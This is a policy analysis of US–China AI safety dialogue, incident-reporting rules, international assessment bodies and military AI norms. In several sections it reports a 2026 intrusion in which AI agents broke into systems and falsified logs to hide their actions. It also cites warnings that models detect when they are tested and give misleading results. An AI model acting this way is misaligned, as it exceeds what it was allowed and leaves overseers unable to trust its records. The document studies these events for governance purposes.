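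No second round of talks followed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", while China's foreign ministry spoke only of an "intergovernmental dialogue".

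The new dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Its first session took place during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives AI two senior sponsors who already meet often, but it could also make the dialogue vulnerable to tariff disputes. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

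### Two versions of the September agreement

The incident channel resulted from Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House and the Chinese government each published an account, and the two match almost sentence for sentence. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
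| Dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

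The two governments differ most visibly on what to call the technology. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it sounds fake, and that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence".

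The two texts probably cover the same systems, because American officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general. Researchers usually keep the word for AI far more capable than people, and by that definition a stray agent in a hospital network might not be an "SI incident". The difference would matter mainly if a government wanted an excuse not to report an incident, and an agreed list of examples would remove that excuse.

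Neither passage limits what either country may build. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up US technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the United Nations should have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports.

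China's account of the summit also said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces. In November the two militaries were still working on the text, and progress had been slow amid differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Defence officials continued to meet, in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters.

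The military memorandum and the AI channel are separate projects run by different officials. If a software failure caused a navy's self-steering boat to ram a foreign ship, the accident would be both a military crisis and an AI incident. Neither government has said which line of communication it would use.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed testing or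 human judgement as topics, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, after a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also gave a narrower version in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

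No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording could apply equally to civilian and military AI. The Shenzhen understanding is wider than the 2024 statement because it extends beyond nuclear weapons. It is also less secure, because the military promise rests on one American official's description, while both leaders affirmed the same words in 2024.

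Bessent's two versions would also permit very different uses of AI. Suppose an air force uses software to pick targets during a bombing campaign. If people must be involved in any military decision, an officer has to take part in choosing each target. But if a person is needed only to launch a major operation, a commander could approve the campaign and leave the software to choose the targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, also raises the question of which decisions require a person and finds no official answer.

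Even the stricter version could become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

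On the day of their meeting, Trump and Xi also agreed to a declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. News accounts of the declaration do not mention AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Putin acknowledged that its goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply.

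The Taiwanese daily UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Public reports do not make clear whether the session took place or what it produced. Expectations were low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed a more demanding topic, what developers must do before they release a system.

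### The hospital case, step by step

Suppose the AI agent in the hospital case belongs to an American company and the hospital is in China. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the channel might handle a very similar case, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table shows how much the two governments had publicly agreed by early December 2026. The gaps would be the same if the countries were reversed.

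| Step | Who would act | What the two governments have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the intrusion | The hospital or the company | Undefined |
| Telling Washington | The company | Undefined in the agreement; left to American rules |
| Deciding whether to notify China | The American government | "Incidents" qualify, but the term is undefined |
| Making and answering the call | Officials on both sides | A direct channel is agreed; its staff are undefined |
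| Showing that nobody ordered the intrusion | The American government, with the company's records | Undefined |
| Responding to the message | The Chinese government | Undefined |
| Reviewing the incident later | Both governments | The dialogue could do this, but the procedure is undefined |

The hospital's technicians would probably notice first, because their systems would be failing, but they could not tell who was responsible. The company could, but only if its records were accurate. In the Hugging Face intrusion, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. A company could therefore give its government a false account in good faith, and the government could repeat it to Beijing.

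The United States can warn China about a serious AI incident only if the company involved has told the US government. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report such incidents. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters before the September talks that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

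American officials would then have to decide whether the event was serious enough for a call. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. In the hospital case, officials using Triolo's trigger would call as soon as the company found that its agent had broken in, perhaps before any surgeon postponed an operation, while those using Chan's would wait until the damage had begun.

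A low threshold would give earlier, more useful warnings, but it would produce many calls about trivial events, and officials might stop treating them as urgent. The governments could use both triggers, sending a routine written notice for any break-in and calling immediately when a hospital or power station is affected. They would still have to settle harder cases. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

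Someone in Beijing then has to answer the call. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They could judge whether the agent's records made sense, but they could not order the armed forces to wait. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that communication should quickly reach the two leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A hospital might or might not qualify, so the staff would need to know in advance whom to alert.

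They would also need to know that the caller was genuine. AI can now imitate an official's voice, and a criminal or a third country might use a fake call to start a quarrel. Colin Kahl, a former American defence official, proposes that the two governments agree on ways to check text and voice messages, and promise not to fake each other's communications. His proposals appear with Sisson's in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

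The hardest step is convincing the other side that no deliberate attack is under way. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and quoted in the same Straits Times article, finds it unclear how either government would do this. The United States could tell China what the company had told the agent to do, how the agent got in, and when the company switched it off. Chinese technicians could check part of this against their own network. If the traffic stopped at the stated minute and the agent had entered by the stated route, the rest would be easier to believe, but it would not be proven, since an intelligence service could also switch off its own tool at the stated time.

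If China believed the message, it could close the gap the agent had used, search other hospitals for the same intruder and delay retaliating while it checked. Nothing published obliges it to do any of this, or even to reply. According to EconoTimes, LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one. A full explanation may also put the sender at risk by revealing a weakness in the company's model that China could exploit. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

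### Preventing crises and preparing for them

Sisson divides cooperation into governance, which tries to make AI-driven military crises less likely, and preparedness, which tries to limit the harm from those that occur anyway. The incident channel is preparedness, because nobody uses it until something has gone wrong. The Shenzhen understanding and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described are governance.

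In Sisson's model, a crisis has four phases: something initiates it, a system acts, the action has an effect, and the injured state responds. The model is about military systems, but the hospital case also fits it. The agent's error initiates the crisis, the break-in is the action, the postponed operations are the effect, and the ministers' decision is the response. A call through the incident channel can influence the response, and may also shorten the effect if the warning is early enough.

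Governments must first decide which crises to try to prevent. Sisson notes that no widely accepted way exists to estimate the likelihood of any type of AI-driven military crisis, so ranking them by risk is largely guesswork. Governments could instead count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause trouble, though they would miss some, or they could start with the systems closest to military use. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who replies to Sisson in the same publication, would combine these methods, starting with mature systems while monitoring new ones. The uncertainty strengthens the case for preparedness, since a well-staffed hotline is useful whichever kind of accident happens first.

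Sisson, Kahl, Sun and Xiao belong to an unofficial US–China dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Some of their proposals would fill the gaps in the hospital case. Kahl suggests a shared catalogue of AI failures and incidents, common definitions of intentional and accidental disruption, and standard procedures for communicating when a military AI system has unintended effects. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical checks that help distinguish a malfunction from a hostile act. The catalogue and definitions would reveal almost nothing about either country's weapons, so they should be among the easiest proposals to accept.

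Other proposals are meant to prevent crises. Kahl would have both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, and require a person's approval before any weapon is fired in routine encounters between their forces. The encounter rule is more precise than the Shenzhen understanding because it covers every shot and specifies the occasion. Sun and Xiao both want agreed red lines. Sun wants them to rule out certain military uses of AI for everyone. Xiao wants them to mark subjects too sensitive for cooperation, so that the two countries could work together on the rest without constantly adding to the list of excluded subjects.

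Kahl also explains why prevention is difficult. Software for cyberattacks may sit on civilian as well as military networks, and it is extremely hard to tell from the outside whether a drone uses AI. A state that shows a rival enough to prove its restraint could expose secrets or help the rival's spies.

American specialists disagree about how much the official dialogue should attempt. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and stolen models. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. In a list of suggested results before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the two countries define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow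 the most advanced AI work.

MacCarthy and Schonander think all this is too much too soon. They would limit the dialogue to regular exchanges between technical experts, without bargaining or binding commitments, and leave red lines until there is more trust. Each side would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, and adopt whatever it found useful from the other. This should work for safety methods, which a country can use without anyone else's consent, but it works less well for the incident channel. If one side reports every break-in and the other reports only physical damage, silence from one will not mean the same as silence from the other, so the governments have to negotiate at least a common threshold for reporting.

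### A channel that could grow, or a symbol

The Cold War gives some reason to hope the channel will grow, since the Washington–Moscow hotline was followed by the agreement on incidents at sea and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The Institute for Security and Technology commentary *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement, and argues that the two governments "need a habit of talking". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

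Chan thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. McGuire believes the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. But McGuire also suspects that the September results are near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough to America in AI to believe it can catch up.

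The sceptical reading is that the two governments want credit for caution while they race to develop AI. Before the September summit Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and after the one in Shenzhen he said "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, the Chinese economist Cui Fan says the United States aims to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

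The channel can still be useful while the two countries race, since either can warn the other about a stray agent without giving up much of its lead. The stronger reason for doubt is that the Geneva talks also began as a first step, and then the official dialogue lapsed for more than two years. The nuclear channels grew over 25 years, beginning after a crisis that had frightened both governments. The United States and China have had no comparable scare over AI, and the technology may develop too quickly for them to take 25 years.

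So far the channel is more a symbol than a working system, but making it work would not take much. Each government could name an office, and the two could agree on a few examples of reportable incidents and place a test call. Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. The AI dialogue may come under more strain after 10 January if the trade truce lapses and the officials who lead the dialogue are also fighting over tariffs.

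## How does knowledge of AI dangers pass between companies, governments and countries?

Most knowledge of AI dangers starts inside a few private companies. It reaches governments through incident reports, voluntary testing and company publications. Some of it crosses borders through networks of officials and scientists, which mainly exchange testing methods and reviews of published research. Information about particular incidents spreads much more slowly. The United States and China rarely give full support to the same technical body.

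Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. The panel adds that most governments, including those of many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They therefore depend on what developers tell them.

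An AI developer is not always the first to learn of a danger from its own systems. In the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face detected the AI agents in its systems and shut them out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reports. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. If the two companies had been in rival countries, the victim's government might have spent those five days guessing who had sent the agents.

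### What companies must report

Several governments have reporting rules that an AI incident could trigger, but these rules differ in what counts as an incident and how long a company may wait to report it.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach in which the model was involved | 5 days |
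| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident as the act defines it | 72 hours |
| China, rules on network incidents | Serious damage to networks or data | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

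The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes as a voluntary guide to complying with the act. They run from when the developer learns its model was involved, so a company that is slow to investigate also reports late.

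China's deadlines are much shorter, partly because they apply to whoever operates the damaged network. A Chinese hospital would notice an intruder at once and have only hours to report it. The rules do not clearly cover a Chinese developer whose agent has damaged a network abroad, which is the case a foreign government would most want to hear about.

The Hugging Face intrusion was the first major test of California's law, and the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state emergency office that receives the reports, told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

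According to the think tank LawAI, three of the law's four categories of incident do not apply because they require death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (California State Assembly, 2025). The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did hide what they were doing, but LawAI doubts that the incident clearly meets every part of the definition.

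In the hospital case, a two-week delay to some operations might not trigger the law either, unless a patient suffered physical harm. Even if the law applied, the company could take 15 days to report unless it saw an imminent danger, while ministers abroad have only a few hours. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California wrote its law to collect evidence for future regulation. Fifteen days is reasonable for that purpose, but a warning system needs a lower threshold and a much shorter deadline.

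After the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation as well (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Large developers already send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Illinois goes further by requiring outside safety auditors (KTVU, 2026, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*). Auditors could find incidents that a company had missed or preferred not to report.

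Even a prompt report would have to get from a state office in Sacramento to the federal officials who run the channel to Beijing. California may forward reports to the federal government but does not have to. Its public summaries, which begin in 2027, will combine incidents without naming companies and by law must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Neither California nor the EU requires the office that receives a report to warn a foreign government.

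### Testing by agreement

Testing can reveal a danger before anyone has to report an incident. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI institute access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 engineers at the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

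This is the fastest transfer of knowledge described in this section, and it worked because both sides wanted the same result. But the agreements are voluntary, and the company decides which version of a model testers see and when. Tests shortly before release would also have come too late for Hugging Face, because one of the models involved was still in internal testing.

### The network of government institutes

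CAISI and its counterparts abroad share what they learn through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

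The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and its members now concentrate on the science of measurement. Agreeing on how to measure a model is easier than agreeing on which risks matter, so the narrower focus may help keep the United States involved. NIST, which houses CAISI, promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

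Members have run three joint tests. The second examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The third, in 2025, dealt with AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second and third tests, and the United States is not among the named participants in either.

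The institutes share methods much more freely than findings. Their first best-practice guide, finished in 2026, covers choosing what to test, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and recording what happened. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish their purpose and method but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, attack a network or get around a model's safeguards. It also recommends keeping some test questions secret, because a model trained on them will score too well.

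Starting with methods is sensible, but comparable tests can correct rivals' misjudgements of each other only if both rivals use them. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is not a member of the network. Chinese evaluators can read the published guide, but the network's members cannot see whether they apply it the same way.

### Scientific assessments

The International AI Safety Report is the older of two efforts to give all governments the same picture of the science. It grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, with about 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. China nominated an adviser for the first edition. The United States also took part in the first but declined to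 endorse the second, according to *Time* magazine.

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research, so it leaves out what companies keep private. Governments can also ignore its findings. Bruun and colleagues note that when France hosted an AI summit in February 2025, the official programme included no slot for the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, to present it, although he discussed it at side events.

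The UN panel is newer and covers more countries. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two members are still American, two are Chinese and one is Russian. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Bengio also co-chairs this panel. The overlap helps the two assessments agree, but it makes their agreement weaker confirmation than agreement between wholly separate groups would be.

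The UN panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. A yearly report cannot keep up with AI, so the panel also writes short briefs. The first, published on 21 September, examined the Hugging Face intrusion. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and their activity had spread to an OpenAI research cluster. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

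The brief took two months, which is quick for a scientific body but far too slow for a crisis. An account by experts from both countries could still correct a false belief about an incident before it became a lasting grievance.

The resolution that created the panel lets it do this only in "the non-military domain". Its report therefore left out autonomous weapons and any misuse of chemical and biological technology that concerns the military. In the hospital case, the panel's members could study how an agent might stray or how a criminal might use one, but they would have much more difficulty studying the possibility that worries the ministers most, that a foreign state sent the agent.

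The same restriction applies to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. All 193 UN members may take part, and 163 countries sent delegations to the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They shared their policies and priorities, and the co-chairs' summary focuses on unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children. No government has to disclose anything about its own models. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

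The United States works inside the institute network but keeps its distance from the UN bodies. It skipped the Dialogue's launch in September 2025 and rejected the initiative, arguing that global governance would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. China is outside the network but takes part in the UN bodies, and its state news agency, Xinhua, covered the panel's July findings at length and without criticism in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

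### Incident records, contact lists and a new centre

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies that does not include China, collects news reports of AI incidents. It has also proposed a common form for recording incidents, with 29 items, seven of them mandatory, so that an incident in Japan could be compared with one in France. Because the collection relies on news reports, it cannot include incidents that companies have kept quiet, and for months it would have contained nothing about the breach of the Australian health portal.

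A UN directory of cyber contacts, which opened in 2024, serves as a partial warning system. More than 100 states have named a diplomat, a technical specialist or both whom other governments can reach about a serious cyber incident. The UN sends each contact a test message every six months. Governments choose what to share and whether to answer questions. The directory was not designed for AI, but if an AI system broke into a hospital's network, the government would care first about the intrusion and only later about what kind of software had caused it. For countries without a direct line to Washington or Beijing, the directory may be the best channel available.

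The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, can take up the military questions that the scientific panel must avoid. In June 2026 it set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which Switzerland and Pakistan helped present. States, companies and researchers can join the centre's Forum, according to Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy*. The centre is meant to offer research, training and continuity between separate sets of talks. It has no right to see classified systems, and it is too new to judge by its results.

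### Scientists who meet without their governments

Chinese and Western scientists have also met unofficially. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in Britain in 2023 and has included Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines. Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* summarises these as covering AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people.

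Participants exchange views on risks and on what governments should forbid. They do not bring company secrets or classified material, but they can discuss subjects that officials avoid, and some advise their governments.

The agreement is less exact than the list suggests. The Hugging Face agents carried out a cyberattack and hid it, which seems to cross two of the lines. But the full wording covers only cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and only systems that consistently mislead people about their dangers. Like California's law, the lines were written with very large harms in mind, and the incidents that occurred were smaller.

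Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research priorities, such as ways to assess the risk of losing control of a system and to verify that a system does what its designers specified. It sets no red lines, so rivals can support it without giving anything up, but it also doesn't commit them to anything.

### Does a shared expert picture lead to agreement?

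The main argument for all this activity comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject. Haas argued that when leaders face a technical problem they do not understand, they turn to such experts to learn what causes it and which responses make sense. If experts who share a view gain influence in several governments, those governments start to want compatible things, and agreement becomes possible.

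Haas had earlier studied the Mediterranean, where marine scientists helped bring hostile neighbours into a common plan against pollution. In the same 1992 collection, Emanuel Adler traced how American strategists developed the idea of nuclear arms control and passed it to Soviet scientists and officials, a process that took more than a decade and helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The nuclear case is closer to AI because the two governments were rivals and the subject was military.

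Haas says the members of an epistemic community share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. AI experts from rival countries share some of these. The Beijing red lines suggest common values, at least among the scientists who chose to attend the meeting.

Accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion differ on its cause. The UN panel treats it as evidence that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in July to describing it as a loss of human control. Khlaaf pointed to faulty rewards on a task that the models had been told to do, and to the known limits of the isolated environments in which developers test them, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. If Khlaaf is right, better containment and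 better-designed tasks would help considerably, but the panel doubts that today's safeguards will hold once agents can plan around them.

Standards of evidence are weaker still. The UN panel warns that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested and can produce misleading results, and that their abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. Marine scientists could agree on how to sample seawater, and the institute network is trying to supply equivalent standards for AI. This makes its guides more important than they look and China's absence from the network more damaging.

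The UN panel's terms require its findings to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. This restriction probably helped the panel attract members from many countries, but it leaves others to turn the findings into agreements.

It is unclear whether the events of September 2026 show that step happening. On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, and within the week the United States and China had agreed on their incident channel. But Trump and Xi had decided in May to resume talks, before the intrusion became public in July, and neither government has credited the panel. The intrusion itself is at least as likely as the panel's brief to have influenced them.

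Haas's mechanism also depends on experts having influence inside the governments that matter. The American government voted against the UN panel's membership and turned down the latest International AI Safety Report, so the scientists with the broadest shared understanding of AI's dangers have the least access to one of the two governments that most need it. American officials do listen to CAISI, and Chinese officials listen to their own institutes. Regular technical meetings between CAISI and the Chinese institutes, which the bilateral dialogue could arrange, would probably do more than another international report.

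## What norms on military AI exist, and do they change behaviour?

Most governments publicly say that people should stay in control of weapons and answer for what AI systems do in war, but no treaty on military AI binds them to this. Far more states support texts about continuing talks than texts about how armed forces should behave. There is little sign that any state has given up a weapon it wanted because of these norms. Since 2025, the United States has backed away from several norms it once promoted.

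### How a norm is said to spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, gives the standard account of how norms take hold. In the first stage (emergence), campaigners, officials or professional bodies persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. If enough others follow, a cascade begins, in which more governments join largely because they care about their standing. In the last stage (acceptance), officials stop debating the norm because it is already in their training manuals and legal checklists.

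Finnemore and Sikkink thought a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters, because some norms cannot achieve their purpose without particular countries. In the campaign against anti-personnel mines, about 60 states had backed a ban by the spring of 1997, and Britain and France, which had both produced mines, began to support it around then. More than 120 states signed the treaty that December.

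By September 2026, 76 states had called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That is more than a third of the UN's 193 members, the share at which a norm should be ready to cascade. But the states that matter most are those that build advanced military AI, and two of them, the United States and Russia, oppose binding rules.

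A vote is weak evidence that a norm restrains anyone, since a state can vote for a norm without giving anything up. Stronger evidence would be an army rewriting its rules after the norm appeared, or passing up a weapon that worked. A government that hides or excuses what it has done also provides evidence, because it accepts that others will judge it. In each case, we have to compare what the state did with what it would have done anyway, since a navy may have no self-targeting torpedo only because its engineers can't yet build one.

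### What the Geneva experts agreed

The longest-running talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. A group of governmental experts has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. It decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

The group has agreed that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, applies to these weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with this law. The second would permit the rest with limits, which might cover where and for how long a weapon may operate.

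The first tier would mainly spell out an existing duty, since using a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants to go further and ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, as well as weapons that target people directly, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The ban on targeting people would cover a gun that fires by itself at anyone who enters a closed border strip, even if its owner could argue that no civilian would ever be there.

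States also had to decide what the people involved must do. Some wanted "meaningful human control", which implies that a person keeps analysing and deciding. Others said the right level of involvement depends on the circumstances. A ship shooting down missiles on the open sea, for instance, may need less supervision than a drone looking for vehicles in a town.

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and by 2025 most states had endorsed it. It won support partly because states could interpret it differently. Austria and Pakistan thought the law already required such control and judgment, while the United States considered the phrase useful guidance but not a legal duty. India and Israel had reservations, including about whether it would apply to design and deployment as well as use.

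The experts finished their three-year mandate on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, their final report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. That is closer to the Austrian position than to the American one. But the United States, Russia and others weakened the rest of the text. It no longer mentions design and development, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also leaves out ethics and all international law except humanitarian law.

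The deletions removed the wording that engineers could have tested a weapon against. The remaining text applies mostly to commanders when they use the weapon, and by then it is too late to redesign it.

### What the dispute over "lethal" is about

China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of autonomous weapons, because it appears in the expert group's title and mandate. Most states want to delete it, arguing that death is an effect of how a weapon is used, not a property of the weapon, and that the word could exempt systems that injure people or destroy equipment. The ICRC suggested adding a sentence saying that the description does not exclude weapons without lethal effects. This won wide support, at first even from Israel and the United States.

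A strict reading of "lethal" could leave clashes between crewless machines outside the rules. If two rival navies send crewless boats into the same strait, the first shot may well be one boat sinking another with nobody aboard either, and that could easily start a crisis.

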